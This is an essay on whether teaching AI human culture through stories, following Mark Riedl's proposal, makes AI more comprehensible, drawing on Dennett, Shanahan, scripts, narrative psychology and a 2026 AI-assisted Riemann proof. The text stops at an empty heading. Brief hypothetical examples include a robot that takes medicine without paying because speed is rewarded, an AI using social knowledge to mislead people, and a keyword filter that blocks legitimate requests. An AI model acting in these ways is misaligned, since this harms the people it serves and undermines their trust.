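# Making AI More Comprehensible and Less Alien through Shared Social and Cultural Understanding

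## The proposal to teach machines human culture through stories

Machine enculturation means teaching a machine the norms, customs, values and manners of a society. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in 2016 that stories are a practical way to do it. He expected an artificial intelligence (AI) taught this way to understand people better and to become easier for people to understand. These claims are often made together, but they are separate, because a machine might guess its users' wishes very well despite the users being unable to predict what it will do next.

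### The complaint about voice assistants

Riedl's short position paper *Computational Narrative Intelligence* (2016) started from the voice assistants of the time, such as Apple's Siri and Microsoft's Cortana, which he called "an *alien* sort of intelligence". Users sometimes found their decisions hard to understand, and Riedl wrote that the assistants often failed because they could not understand what users were trying to accomplish, or why.

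He gave no data for this, but interviews from the same period support much of it. Luger and Sellen (2016), in *Like Having a Really bad PA*, interviewed 14 regular users of Siri, Google Now and Cortana. Half said they did not know what their assistant could do, and all but four were unsure whether it could learn. One man said that when he asked for today's weather and then for tomorrow's, the assistant offered a web search for "what about tomorrow". People adapted by reducing their requests to keywords. After typically two to six failures at a task, they formed a judgement of the assistant and often used it only for simple tasks such as reminders.

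The interviews support Riedl's complaint about these systems better than his view that they fail because they lack an understanding of human society. Users most often blamed failures on the software getting their words or commands wrong, and many of their other troubles came from a lack of feedback about what the system could do and what it was doing. A better microphone and a list of working commands might have fixed much of this without giving Siri any such understanding. The interviews covered only 14 volunteers, 12 of them British, so they can show that a problem exists but not how common it is.

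### Stories in place of a user manual

Riedl's proposal begins with narrative intelligence, which he defined as the ability to craft, tell, understand and respond emotionally to stories. People tell stories all day, over dinner, in the news and in training courses. In 2016, computers only repeated stories that people had written, as in e-books and games. Riedl suggested that a computer with narrative intelligence could answer questions about a story, invent practice scenarios for trainees, or foresee that a piece of news would upset its reader. It could also describe its own behaviour as a narrative, including what would have happened in different circumstances. He hypothesised that people without technical training would follow such an explanation more easily, because the human mind is tuned for narrative.

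Enculturation was the more ambitious part of the plan. Riedl argued that a machine that had absorbed a society's norms could relate to people more readily and would avoid harming them or causing social disruption. One common way to shape a machine's conduct is reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things out, receives rewards for desirable behaviour and penalties for undesirable behaviour, and training adjusts it towards behaviour that earns more reward. Someone can decide what to reward in a board game, but Riedl thought nobody could write out a complete set of values or rewards by hand for ordinary social life. In a perfect world, "humanity would come with a user manual" that a computer could scan. Without one, he proposed to use the collected fiction of different cultures.

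Stories might teach machines human culture because their protagonists mostly live by the values of the culture that produced them, whether they are eating at a restaurant or saving the world. The tale in which George Washington confesses to chopping down a cherry tree teaches honesty without stating a rule. In *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values*, Riedl told the Atlanta public radio station WABE that a culture's stories "implicitly encode the values of the writers", and that he hoped to reverse-engineer those values. Stories also have an advantage over physically showing a robot what to do, because they can spell out what a character is thinking, which an onlooker can't see, and their lessons may apply well beyond one setting.

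The proposal has considerable drawbacks, many of which Riedl listed himself. Stories contain actions that a machine cannot perform. They also jump around in time and rely on metaphor. They rarely make their values explicit, so he expected that extracting those values would require something like human-level reading comprehension. The most awkward problem is that writers leave out whatever they expect readers to know. Stories worth telling are, in his phrase, "outliers from each other". A news report of a bank robbery, for example, covers what made that robbery newsworthy, so a system trained on a whole archive of such reports would never learn what all bank robberies have in common.

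This is central to the plan because the knowledge an assistant lacks is often the kind that seems too obvious to write down. Riedl suggested asking many people online to write deliberately typical accounts of everyday situations. He also pointed to children's books, which explain what to expect at the doctor's or on the first day of school, and to stories that make a point of some unexpected event, which let a careful reader infer what normally happens. Each of these helps, though the first two limit the material to plain, instructive tales, a much smaller collection than human fiction as a whole.

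In a popular version of the argument for HuffPost, Riedl conceded that an enculturated AI might not always act morally, just as people don't. An AI is also always enculturated into a specific society. Riedl spoke of AI adopting "the values of a particular society" in Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), a press release about Quixote, an early system that derived its rewards from stories. A machine that seems familiar to one group could therefore remain strange to another.

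### Understanding people and being understood by them

The 2016 paper makes its claim about comprehension in only one sentence, near the end, where Riedl wrote that machine enculturation "may give us a way forward" to AIs that understand humans better and "make themselves more comprehensible—less alien—to humans". He separated these two ideas more clearly in the abstract of an April 2016 talk, *Why Artificial Intelligence Should Read and Write Stories*, where he hypothesised that narrative intelligence can make it easier for AI systems to understand humans and for humans to understand the behaviour of AI systems.

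Three years later, Riedl (2019) built an essay, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, on this division between AI systems that understand people and AI systems that help people understand them. He explained the need for both through theory of mind, the ability to explain and predict what others do from their beliefs, desires and intentions. People habitually apply this ability to machines, but it fails because machines do not solve problems as people do and may reach bizarre solutions even when working as intended. Machines also have trouble understanding people, because they did not grow up in a society and miss the beliefs and norms that surround human behavior.

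Riedl's main example on the machine's side is what he called a commonsense goal failure. A person leaves part of a goal unstated because any human would know it, and the system follows the instruction literally. For example, a robot sent to fetch a prescription quickly might take the drug without paying. To fill such gaps, the system needs common knowledge, both declarative (cars drive on the right) and procedural (a waiter does not bring the bill until somebody asks for it). Riedl noted that existing databases of declarative facts were incomplete and that very little ready-made material covered procedural norms. Stories and other writing could supply the missing knowledge.

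Riedl also considered how machines could explain themselves to people. When a machine does something baffling, people want to ask why. An engineer may then inspect the system, but an ordinary user more likely wants what Riedl called remedy, a way to correct the failure or get compensation for it. An explanation can help by correcting the user's understanding of the machine. Among other techniques, Riedl recommended the rationale, which explains an act after the fact as a person who had done the same thing might, whether or not it describes the real cause.

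Riedl wrote that AI systems make decisions differently from people, but that procedural common sense still makes their behaviour "more recognizable to people". He also denied that human-centred AI "must think like a human" or be cognitively plausible. Under the proposal, engineers need only build systems whose behaviour and explanations fit human expectations, which is far more practical than copying the human mind. But a machine could meet that standard while its inner workings remained thoroughly foreign, and its users would see only the behaviour and explanations.

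### The argument as numbered premises

Riedl never set the argument out as a list. Put together from the two papers, it runs roughly as follows.

1. People find AI hard to understand partly because it lacks social knowledge that they take for granted.
2. Stories and social norms carry that knowledge.
3. An AI system can learn the knowledge from them, and so infer better what people want.
4. The system will then act more as people expect.
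5. The system can explain itself in terms that lay people follow.

**Conclusion:** people comprehend the AI better.

The interviews with Siri users suggest that the word "partly" in premise 1 matters. The argument also shifts from the machine's knowledge of people, in premises 2 and 3, to people's knowledge of the machine, in the conclusion. It depends on premises 4 and 5 to connect the two, and it could fail in several places.

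A system might learn that customers queue and pay, yet still grab the medicine if its training rewards speed. Premise 3 would then hold, but premise 4 would not. Or the system might behave as people expect in every familiar situation and surprise them in the first unfamiliar one. If comprehending an AI means being able to predict what it will do in new cases and to say correctly what its behaviour depends on, people would comprehend such a system poorly. A problem for premise 5 is that an explanation lay people follow easily can still be wrong.

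Riedl offered the conclusion as a hypothesis, and his evidence does not establish it. In 2016 he cited one proof of concept, in which a system learned to imitate behaviour from simple crowdsourced stories. This bears on premises 3 and 4. In 2019 he added an experiment in which humanlike rationales promoted trust, rapport, familiarity and comfort among non-experts. A person can have all of these feelings about a machine and still predict its behaviour badly. Neither paper reports a test of whether people could predict a story-trained system more accurately than an ordinary one.

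### What changed after 2016

When Riedl wrote the position paper, neural networks trained on collections of stories generated poor stories. He attributed this to the complexity of human narratives and the need for very large training sets. Developers have since built such training sets and used them to train large language models.

A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. In later slides, *Automated Story Generation as a Lens for Fundamental Artificial Intelligence*, Riedl wrote the quantity such a model estimates as

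Pr(wordₙ | wordₙ₋ₖ, …, wordₙ₋₂, wordₙ₋₁; θ)

This is the probability of each possible next word, given the *k* words before it. The symbol θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. To write a story, the program picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers train these models in stages. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months and acquires a broad base of information. Developers then refine the model through fine-tuning, which is further training on a more specific set of examples to improve it in some area. At this stage they often also use reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer. In one of the report's examples, a model that has seen enough Romantic poetry can recognise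 new poems in that style and produce more of them.

A University of Illinois course page describes the training material as "roughly all text on the Internet". That includes an enormous number of stories, and presumably also the etiquette guides and advice columns that explicitly state much of what stories omit. This largely meets the first condition of Riedl's proposal, that a machine should learn from the accumulated writing of human societies. In 2016, researchers had to build small agents to test his predictions, but they can now test them on systems in everyday use.

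Language model pretraining only partly matches Riedl's proposal. He wanted machines to imitate protagonists, but pretraining rewards only accurate prediction, so a model must learn to continue the villain's lines as well as the hero's. Developers then shape the model's behavior with fine-tuning and human feedback, which makes it hard to know how much of a present-day assistant's politeness comes from stories.

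It is also unclear how much less alien this reading has made the machines. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, describes Claude as having emerged mainly from "a vast wealth of human experience" and as humanlike in many ways, yet not human. Claude can lack persistent memory and can run as many copies at once. It may also be uncertain whether its reports about its own workings are accurate. This is a developer's description of its own product, not an experiment, but reading more novels would not remove these differences.

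Riedl wrote in his slides that the internal state of a neural story generator is probably not the same as a human reader's understanding of the story world, and that nothing requires the next event to follow in a way that readers would understand. He still included the line "Path to human-AI interaction runs through stories" among his concluding thoughts.

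## What makes an AI alien or comprehensible

Riedl used the word "alien" for more than one thing. In 2016 he applied it to voice assistants whose decisions puzzled their users, a complaint mostly about what a machine does. In 2019 he wrote that the way intelligent systems solve problems is "fundamentally alien" to people without training in computer science or AI, which is about how a machine works inside. Fixing one of these problems does not necessarily fix the other.

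### Three senses of "alien"

An AI can be alien because its inner process is unlike human thought, because it behaves in ways people do not expect, or because people cannot follow the reasons for what it does. Reasons here are the considerations that led to the output, such as the steps of a calculation. In *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, a dissertation on the styles of game-playing programs, Lin (2025) similarly treats differences in process as internal and differences in outcome as external.

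These kinds of strangeness often occur separately. Riedl's imaginary pharmacy robot surprises its owner by taking the medicine without paying, but anyone can follow the reason once they are told that this was faster. A program that reads X-rays might flag the same tumours as a radiologist, which would surprise nobody, but do it by weighing thousands of pixel patterns that no doctor could follow. Both machines work quite unlike a brain, but a friend with an ordinary human brain can also baffle everyone by suddenly resigning from a good job.

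Riedl's proposal concerns an AI's behaviour and reasons. He did not require its inner process to resemble human thinking.

### What comprehension requires

A person comprehends an AI when they can predict what it will do in new cases and correctly say what its behaviour depends on. Either ability can exist without the other. Suppose a bank's program refuses loans to people with low incomes, and a clerk notices only that it refuses nearly everyone from one poor district. The clerk can predict most decisions from the address, but will be wrong when a well-paid surgeon from that district applies. Conversely, someone may know that a weather program's forecasts depend on air pressure but be unable to predict whether it will forecast rain.

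The cases have to be new because people can memorise old ones. Comprehension also comes in degrees and covers only some of an AI's behaviour. For example, a user might know exactly which requests an assistant will refuse but be unable to guess what jokes it will tell.

Perceived understanding, a person's own report of having understood, can exist without any comprehension. In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981) used astrology as an example of a strategy that fails to predict. He wrote that when a horoscope comes true, it is either by luck or because the prophecy was so vague that almost any outcome would have confirmed it. A believer may still feel that the horoscope explained a great deal.

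A machine's likeness to humans is distinct from a person's comprehension of it. Lin distinguishes likeness that comes from biological constraints, from psychology, and from social and cultural consensus, so a program could have human manners without human reaction times. A resemblance helps people predict a machine's behavior only if it extends to the behavior in question.

Trust is a willingness to rely on something. People can trust what they don't understand, as passengers trust an autopilot they can't explain. Understanding can also reduce trust, as when a homeowner knows when a faulty boiler will cut out. Riedl reported that humanlike rationales raise trust, but he left open how incorrect ones affect it.

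Researchers' knowledge of a model's mechanism is a different kind of understanding, and it may be of little use to anyone else. Riedl noted that even experts can struggle to interpret a trained model, and that most tools for doing so serve specialists who want to debug it. He gave an example of a literal explanation from a system trained by reinforcement learning: numerous trials indicated that this action had the highest likelihood of maximising future reward. The same explanation fits nearly every action the system takes, so it doesn't help a user predict the next one.

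### Predicting a machine from its purposes

Most users will never inspect an AI's mechanism, but they can still predict a good deal of its behavior. Dennett described three strategies, or "stances", that people use to make such predictions.

Someone taking the physical stance works out what a thing consists of and what is acting on it, then uses the laws of physics to predict what it will do. Chemists do this in the laboratory, and so does a cook who foresees what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. Someone taking the design stance ignores what the thing is made of and assumes that it will do what its designers intended. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. This method works only while the thing functions as designed, so predicting what a clock full of liquid helium will do requires the physical stance.

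People can take the intentional stance when they can't work out even a thing's design. They treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predict that it will act on its beliefs to get what it wants. Under Dennett's default rules, the agent believes the truths that its experience has made available and that are relevant to its interests, and it wants survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. Attributing a false belief or a bizarre desire to it requires a special explanation.

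Predictions made this way are coarse but powerful. A chess player typically has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering, so an observer using the stance can rule out most moves even when they can't predict the exact one. Similarly, an observer can't foresee a stock trader's exact deals but may be very confident that the trader will not buy utilities today.

A lay user can have roughly this kind of comprehension of an AI. A user might reliably predict that an assistant will refuse to forge a prescription, and know that the refusal depends on the forgery and not on the word "prescription", without being able to predict any sentence of the reply. Within those limits, the user meets both parts of the definition. The design stance covers simpler matters, such as what happens when the user presses the button for a new conversation.

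Someone who applies the default rules for humans to a language model may predict it badly, because the model does not get hungry and its "experience" is mostly text. Riedl's proposal can be read as a way of making more of those defaults true of machines. If a machine has learned the norm that customers pay, and acts on it, then a user who assumes that it will pay is right. This seems to be the best argument that a machine's social knowledge helps people predict it.

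Dennett also considered the objection that a lectern could count as a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This always correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. Dennett replied that the stance added no predictive power, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. A fair test of comprehension therefore needs cases that people would often get wrong without it.

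Dennett held that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it predicts behavior is an objective fact. He also held that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs. Many readers will reject that claim, but they can still use the stance as a tool. It has limits even with people. When someone holds contradictory beliefs or is self-deceived, the rules don't clearly determine what that person believes. An assistant that answered the same question differently on Monday and Tuesday would presumably raise a similar problem.

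### Minds that differ in behaviour and in kind

The intentional stance was developed for agents with fairly stable beliefs and desires, and a language model may not be one. Murray Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, argued that chat systems seem very human-like on the surface but are "radically exotic" underneath. Because a model produces probabilities for the next word, a user can rewind a conversation and get a different continuation. Shanahan therefore thought it better to picture the model as playing a set of characters, all consistent with the conversation so far, than as playing one fixed character.

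Ordinary psychological words can still help people predict how the character will behave, but they mislead when they create false expectations about the system. Shanahan observed that nobody who says a thermostat "thinks it's too cold" expects to chat with it about the weather, but saying that ChatGPT thinks a certain player is the Wimbledon champion suggests that one could talk to it about tennis. He added that the more a system can check its words against the world and act in it, the more literally people may speak of its beliefs and goals. Present-day agents can do much more of both than earlier systems could.

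An AI can differ in kind from humans without its behaviour showing it. Shanahan (2025) pointed out in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* that an operator can suspend a language model between one word and the next for any length of time without changing its eventual output. Animals cannot pause like this. If a cook's brain stopped in mid-action, the pan would boil over. The model's process is very different from human thought in this respect, but the user would notice only a delay.

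Shanahan placed minds on a map with human-likeness on one axis and capacity for consciousness on the other, though he admitted that the diagram was philosophically problematic and purely rhetorical. Chat systems are very human-like in their command of language, but he judged them more exotic in other respects than a bee, an octopus or a cat, which have bodies and share a biological heritage with people. He also imagined an entity whose behaviour is as complex as a human society's but unintelligible to everyone. He argued that words like "conscious" have no application to such an entity, and called the empty region of the map where people might be tempted to put it the "void of inscrutability".

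His subject is consciousness rather than comprehension, but his examples also suggest how something strange can become less so. An octopus differs greatly from a person in habitat, body and nervous system, yet a diver can follow one, put unfamiliar objects within its reach and gradually work out what it is doing. In a more fanciful example, people find a featureless white cube on the Moon. Scientists discover that its internal heat patterns are a computation that simulates a world with an agent in it. Engineers then add an object they control to the simulated world, so that people can interact with the agent.

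In these stories, people come to understand the octopus and the agent in the cube through study and long acquaintance, though neither learns any human customs. Shanahan doubted that anyone could have such an encounter with a purely textual system, because it shares no world of objects with its users. That may matter for ascribing consciousness, but a person can learn to predict a chatbot from text alone. So if people can accurately predict a story-trained assistant after using it for a year, their practice might explain this better than its training on stories does.

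### A calculator, a liar and a filter

A pocket calculator is not at all human-like, yet people find it easy to comprehend. They could not state the product of 4,817 and 392 in advance, but they know that the calculator will give the correct answer and that the answer depends only on the keys pressed. Even so, people can understand a calculator slightly less well than they think. Many cheap calculators perform operations in the order they are entered, so 2 + 3 × 4 gives 20, while someone who knows the rules of arithmetic may expect 14.

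A practised liar thinks as humans do and shares the victim's culture. The victim still predicts the liar's behaviour badly, because the intentional stance relies heavily on what people say they want. Dennett called a person's unforced word the very best evidence of a desire, and the liar falsifies that evidence. Once the victim discovers the real aim, perhaps an inheritance, the liar's behaviour may become quite predictable. This case is awkward for the enculturation argument because social knowledge makes people better at lying. A machine that understands people better could become harder for them to comprehend if it used that knowledge to mislead them.

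A system can be comprehensible and still be bad. A filter that refuses every request containing the word "bomb" blocks a historian writing about the Blitz and a child who wants to make a bath bomb, but allows a request for explosives that uses another word. Yet anyone who knows the rule can predict every decision and explain why it was made. A sensible-sounding explanation can make the filter harder to comprehend. A user who hears that it "blocks dangerous requests" will wrongly expect it to help with the bath bomb.

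### A proof that few people can follow

All of these machines are simple, and the difficulty with the liar is social. Some AI output is hard to follow for technical reasons. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude model. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …

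which mathematicians extend to complex values of *s*. Apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every *s* at which the function equals zero has real part ½. This puts tight limits on how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value.

The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a statement from the Lean and Mathlib communities the following day, reported that dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the right theorem, and several independent checkers had accepted it. The proof is correct, and most number theorists already believed the result. But Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026).

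Terence Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day by how far people had "digested" them. The most digested was a proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow, which people could read. The least digested was the Riemann proof, which appeared on early analysis to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a large body of conjectures and theorems linking number theory to other fields.

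A mathematician who understood the proof could say which steps matter most and whether the same method would settle related problems. A list of what the proof formally depends on does not provide this. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that its theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. This is accurate, but many other Lean theorems rest on the same three. An account of what something depends on is useful only if it distinguishes that thing from other cases, and the explanation that an action maximised expected reward also fails to do this.

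People have made progress since then. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. They also posted a "readable" edition of 300,000 lines, so a shorter proof is not necessarily easier to read. Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory. By 22 November, the guide had reduced the argument to thirteen hypotheses, which it does not prove. On 2 December, Olga Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026) offered a short derivation but did not derive one essential bound.

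Social knowledge could have done little about the main difficulty, because familiarity with stories, manners or fairness doesn't make the theorems that the proof draws on any fewer or easier. Human-written proofs can pose the same problem. Leo Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. A fellow mathematician had been reading the draft for months when it went online that same day. About eight hours later, word came that readers using AI models had found problems in it.

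Social knowledge may help more with exposition, because explaining something well requires a good guess at what the reader already knows. In *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, Casey Dunn (2026) had Claude Fable 5.2 write an interactive account for lay readers. It starts from a sum they could do by hand and draws its terms as shrinking blocks. Mathematicians have their own customs about what counts as a good explanation. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao wanted the field to value the work of giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". An AI that had learned those customs could probably write better papers.

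To explain a proof, an AI would first need to have the ideas in a form that people can use. Its explanation might also be readable but fail to match the proof. Torres cites Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who showed that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the written one. A reader could follow every line of the written proof and still not know why the computer-checked version is correct.

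Understanding a proof is also different from understanding the AI that helped find it. Someone who mastered the Riemann argument would know why the theorem is true, but not what Claude could prove next. Even experts find that hard to predict. In October, five weeks before the proof appeared, Tao said on a podcast that the hypothesis was beyond current AI and that he expected further progress from people and AI together around 2050, as Tony Zador recalls in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*.

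### Ratings, predictions and causes

Different kinds of strangeness need different measurements. Ratings are the easiest to collect. People mark on a scale how well they understand a system, how human it seems or how much they trust it. Ratings are the right tool for measuring perceived understanding and trust. They can also show whether a machine *seems* alien, but not whether its inner process is unlike human thought. Researchers have to examine the mechanism to establish that. For instance, if a model's computation stopped for a minute between two words, a user would notice the delay but could not tell what caused it.

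To test whether people find a system's behaviour unexpected, researchers show them examples of it and ask them to predict how the system will respond to new inputs. Researchers also need a comparison group that doesn't receive the explanation or training being studied. Otherwise, they may credit it with predictions that anyone could make, as Dennett's lectern example shows. One measure, normalised simulatability gain, is the share of an observer's prediction errors that an explanation removes. The questions should suit what a lay user can understand, so asking whether the assistant will refuse is fairer than asking which words it will use.

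Researchers can test whether people can follow a system's reasons by asking them which feature of a case determined the output, then changing only that feature and running the system again. With the word filter, they would replace "bomb" with "explosive device" and leave the rest of the request unchanged. The filter would now let the request through, so anyone who had said that it responds to danger would be wrong. For a proof, an examiner could remove one assumption and ask a mathematician where the argument first fails.

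## How shared stories and norms help people understand one another

People seldom need such tests to understand one another. Someone who sits down in an unfamiliar restaurant knows that a stranger will soon bring a menu, and that this depends on the kitchen being open rather than on the stranger's mood. Riedl assumes that people understand one another this easily largely because they share social knowledge (premise 1), and that stories and norms carry this knowledge (premise 2). Researchers had debated both claims about humans for decades before he applied them to machines.

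### The restaurant script

A script is the usual sequence of events in a familiar situation. *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (Schank and Abelson, 1975) introduced the idea so that a program called SAM could understand text about mundane events. Such text leaves common knowledge unstated, a problem Riedl also faced four decades later. In an example from Schank's *Using Knowledge to Understand*, John goes into a restaurant, orders a hamburger, finds it tasteless and asks "the waitress" to yell at the chef. The story hasn't mentioned a waitress before, but the reader accepts "the" because a restaurant normally has one.

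Schank's restaurant script has four roles (customer, waitress, chef and cashier) and a purpose, which is to become less hungry and get some pleasure. For the customer it runs through four scenes:

1. **Entering:** go in, find a table, sit down.
2. **Ordering:** receive the menu, read it, decide, tell the waitress.
3. **Eating:** receive the food and eat it.
4. **Exiting:** ask for the bill, tip the waitress, pay the cashier, leave.

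Each action creates the conditions for the next. The sequence can branch, since customers in a cafeteria take their food from a counter and some restaurants let them pay at the table. Schank thought that a restaurant script had to include eating and paying. Readers don't always apply the script when they see the word "restaurant". If they read that someone delivered fuel oil to a restaurant, they don't expect the driver to order lunch.

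Schank was writing about how to understand text, but the same knowledge also lets people predict one another. A fuller version of the script in Bower (1979) includes what the staff do. When the customer signals, the waitress comes to the table, takes the order to the cook, brings the food and later writes the bill. A customer who knows this can predict most of what she will do for him without guessing what she is thinking. She can predict him in the same way, and brings his meal on the assumption that he will pay for it.

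Scripts don't cover unfamiliar situations. Schank noted that someone who has never been to a football game has no script for one, though having seen other games will help. Some acts don't belong to any script. If John wants to become chief supervisor at the plant and decides to get some arsenic, the reader has to work out a plan, meaning a goal and a way of reaching it. Schank sketched a plan for getting an object that somebody else controls. The options include asking, bargaining, threatening and stealing, and the choice depends partly on whether the planner is honest.

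Riedl's imaginary robot, which takes the medicine without paying, can be seen as having a plan for getting things but no script for a pharmacy. The script includes paying, whereas a plan leaves stealing open as one of several ways to succeed. An onlooker therefore has much less to guess about someone who is following a script.

### Stories and reasons

The psychologist Jerome Bruner thought that people use narrative to organise their experience of human affairs. He distinguished a mode of thought that relies on logic and evidence from one that makes sense of people's intentions and what becomes of them, and held that neither reduces to the other. His paper *The Narrative Construction of Reality* describes narratives as versions of reality that people accept because of convention and "narrative necessity", rather than because anyone has verified them.

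The sentence about the arsenic shows how this works. Most readers see an ambitious poisoner almost at once, and that story connects the two facts. But the arsenic might be for rats in John's cellar. A story can organise the facts well and still be false, so the feeling that an act makes sense is only perceived understanding. People would usually check the story by asking John.

In *The Narrative Practice Hypothesis*, the philosopher Hutto gave stories a more specific role in how children learn to explain people's actions by their reasons. A reason, in his sense, combines at least one belief with at least one desire. For example, a woman heads for a cabin in the woods because she wants quiet and believes she will find it there. Children learn to understand desires and beliefs separately. By about two, they understand that different people want different things. Some years later they pass the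 false-belief test, in which a puppet called Maxi sees biscuits put in one cupboard and then leaves the room. An experimenter moves the biscuits to another cupboard, and the child has to say where Maxi will think they are.

Hutto argued that passing this test is not enough, because a child may know what beliefs and desires are without knowing how they combine. He compared such a child to a cook who has the ingredients for a cake but no recipe. His narrative practice hypothesis is that children normally learn how beliefs and desires combine from stories about people who act for reasons, told with an adult's help. Little Red Riding Hood wants her grandmother to feel better and thinks that treats will help, so she carries a basket through the woods. She mistakes the wolf in the bed for her grandmother, and runs away only when she realises her error. The adult stops to ask why she acts as she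 does, and corrects the child's answers. Children also learn from many such tales that character, history and circumstances affect what people do.

Hutto thought that children need no inborn theory of mind to learn this pattern, because the stories themselves contain it. The pattern would still be visible if someone replaced the verbs "wants" and "thinks" with neutral symbols. He added that simple neural networks can learn more complicated grammatical patterns. This gives premise 2 some support, since it suggests that a machine could also learn the pattern from stories.

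In *Folk Psychological Narratives*, a review of Hutto's later book of the same name, Tollefsen doubted that the stories contain so much. She looked through her own children's books and found that the stories rarely give reasons. The Curious George books, for example, describe what the monkey does and leave the reader to work out why. If a parent explains why, then the parent does the teaching and the text only prompts it. She also doubted that most children have adults who discuss stories with them in this way.

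Hutto can answer much of this, because his hypothesis includes how adults tell and discuss stories with children. The adult's questions are part of the practice, and gossip or an ordinary conversation about why somebody left a party works as well as a book. This reply defends his account of children but makes it less useful to Riedl, who hoped that a machine could learn from the stories alone. Nobody asks a language model questions about the stories during pretraining. However, its training text presumably includes many essays and forum posts about why characters behave as they do, and these might replace some of the adult's contribution.

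Evidence from different cultures gives Hutto partial support. *Narratives, culture, and folk psychology* (2016) reports that storytelling about minds correlates with cultural differences in how children learn to understand false beliefs, but doesn't seem to be the main cause. Learning the words for mental states seems to matter more. The same article favors Hutto's account for the varied and ambiguous cases of everyday life. His hypothesis assumes that the child already grasps belief, so the finding about false beliefs barely weakens it. Stories probably teach people how to apply the idea of a reason to particular cases, but there is less evidence that they supply the idea itself.

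Hutto also thought that people use this skill less often than philosophers suppose. In most daily encounters, the roles and rules are so well established that nobody needs to think about beliefs and desires. People look for a reason when someone does something odd, but then their guesses are often wrong. He judged that the chance of guessing correctly is "more or less inversely proportional to need". Asking the person is usually better, because they can also fit the answer to whatever the questioner finds puzzling.

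### How people make one another predictable

If people guess badly at one another's reasons, something else must explain why they cooperate so well. In *What Is Mindshaping?*, Zawidzki (2026) reverses the explanation many psychologists give, which is that humans coordinate better than other primates because they are better at mindreading, or inferring what others think. He objects that any behaviour fits an unlimited number of possible thoughts, because what a person does depends on a whole network of beliefs and desires. The same sight may frighten one person and leave another indifferent because they know different things about it.

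Zawidzki argues that people have made one another easier to understand by making themselves more alike. Children imitate adults closely, sit through lessons, learn norms and tell stories about who they are. He calls such practices mindshaping. They lead members of a society to notice the same facts and prefer the same outcomes, so an observer can ignore most of the thoughts that could in principle explain an act. The process continues throughout life, as people adjust their behaviour to fit roles that others recognise.

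In *Mind-making practices*, McGeer (2015) defends a similar view by comparing it to chess. A novice learns the rules and then, through practice and correction, learns to think in ways that suit the game. This lets a skilled player see what an opponent is up to, which someone who doesn't play cannot. If the opponent moves a rook diagonally, the player objects rather than looking for a new theory of the opponent's behaviour, and one of them has to back down. McGeer thinks people treat one another similarly in daily life. When a friend says something that contradicts all the evidence, people demand an explanation or tell the friend to think again.

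Such pressure can work even when it is phrased as a description. Peters (2018), in *The complementarity of mindshaping and mindreading*, describes a 1975 experiment by Miller and colleagues on children who dropped litter. The experimenters repeatedly told one group that they ought to be tidy, and these children improved moderately but later littered as much as a control group. They told another group that they *were* tidy. These children littered much less, and the improvement lasted.

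Zawidzki names bootstrapping as the main challenge to the hypothesis. The objection is that people can hardly shape one another to meet expectations unless they can already tell fairly reliably what others are thinking. For example, a teacher has to see that a pupil has misunderstood before correcting the mistake. In *Mindshaping*, Zawidzki (2013) held that the process started from simpler abilities that humans share with other species. Huebner (2013), in a review also titled *Mindshaping*, explains what such abilities might be like. Young infants treat people, hands and even boxes as things that pursue goals by efficient means, which lets them anticipate some behaviour without attributing any beliefs. On this account, early humans could have begun shaping one another with such abilities, and accurate judgements about beliefs came later.

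Other critics doubt that mindreading was ever so difficult. *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?* argues that people can reasonably attribute a belief without ruling out every alternative. In another version of the false-belief test, a child may sensibly expect a puppet called Sally to look for her marble where she left it, even though somebody might have told Sally that it had moved. Peters adds that stereotypes are often accurate and narrow down what an observer has to consider. He concludes that shaping minds and reading them depend on each other. The littering experiment partly supports him, since the children responded better to what sounded like a sincere belief about them than to a demand.

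These critics dispute which ability comes first, but Riedl's argument depends only on the weaker claim that people who conform to shared norms are easier to predict. Peters accepts that mindreading works better because of mindshaping.

McGeer offers some everyday support for this claim. People have more trouble understanding those from unfamiliar cultures, for example when a nod, bow or wave means something different. She also observes that autistic and non-autistic people find each other equally hard to understand, and argues that the two groups regulate their behaviour by different norms. However, the difficulty might be mutual for another reason. If people understand others by imagining themselves in their place, any large difference between two minds should make it hard for each to understand the other.

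### Simulation and compliance

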